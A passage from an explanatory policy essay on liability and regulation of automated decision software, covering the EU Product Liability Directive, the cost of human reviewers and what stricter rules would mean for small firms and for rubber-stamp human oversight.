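When an office is fully liable for its errors, reviewers are worth only the errors they prevent. In the invented benefits office, the software makes 600 wrong recommendations a month. Four hurried caseworkers cost €19,200 and leave 552 wrong decisions, while ten with enough time would cost €48,000 and leave 228. If the office had to pay a fixed sum for each wrong decision, having no reviewers would be cheapest below about €129 per error, and having ten would be cheapest above that. Having four hurried caseworkers would never be cheapest. Under an exemption clause, however, the office benefits from their presence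 regardless of how many errors they prevent.

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers software, goes some way in this direction. It is due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, once the claimant shows that it is likely. Another party's mistake does not reduce a company's liability to the injured person, so a patient could recover in full from the maker of defective software even if a doctor carelessly approved its advice.

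The directive helps a driver less than a pedestrian. If a defect in a supervised car injures its inattentive driver, a court may reduce the driver's compensation for the driver's own fault. The directive also covers injury, property damage and loss of data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss, so someone who unfairly loses a job or a loan cannot claim under it. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have eased the burden of proof in other claims, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

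Liability works best for serious, visible harm such as a car crash, because few people sue over a small loss. It would do little about a ranking tool that slightly disadvantages thousands of applicants.

### What stricter rules could cost

Any of these reforms could drive useful tools off the market, especially simple ones that earn little. Legislators can limit the loss by exempting specific functions, such as finding duplicates or translating documents, where mistakes are easy to spot or undo. The EU filter shows that such a list is possible, though companies will argue about which functions it covers.

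Fixed costs would again fall hardest on small firms, and large companies can also help write the rules. Internet Info Agency reported that the drafters of China's standard included BYD, Xiaomi, Tesla's Shanghai subsidiary and a Huawei affiliate. Their expertise is useful, but they may be able to afford a demanding test more easily than a start-up could. Regulators could help small firms by publishing shared test cases and asking for less evidence from firms that handle few cases. Exempting every small firm would go too far, because a five-person company can sell software that ranks a million applicants.

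If human supervision no longer qualifies a system for lighter regulation, some firms will remove the human. The effect depends on what that person was doing. Patients would lose little if Cigna removed the doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on each denial, and they might gain if the insurer then had to admit that software was making the decisions. Removing a pathologist who makes an independent diagnosis would be a real loss, but the stricter category can prevent it by requiring human oversight.

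Human involvement can also be valuable without making decisions more accurate. Someone who loses a benefit may want to explain their circumstances to a person, even if the software was right. An official who merely approves refusals does not give them that chance, but a right to speak to someone who can change the decision would. The office would need staff only for the people who used that right.
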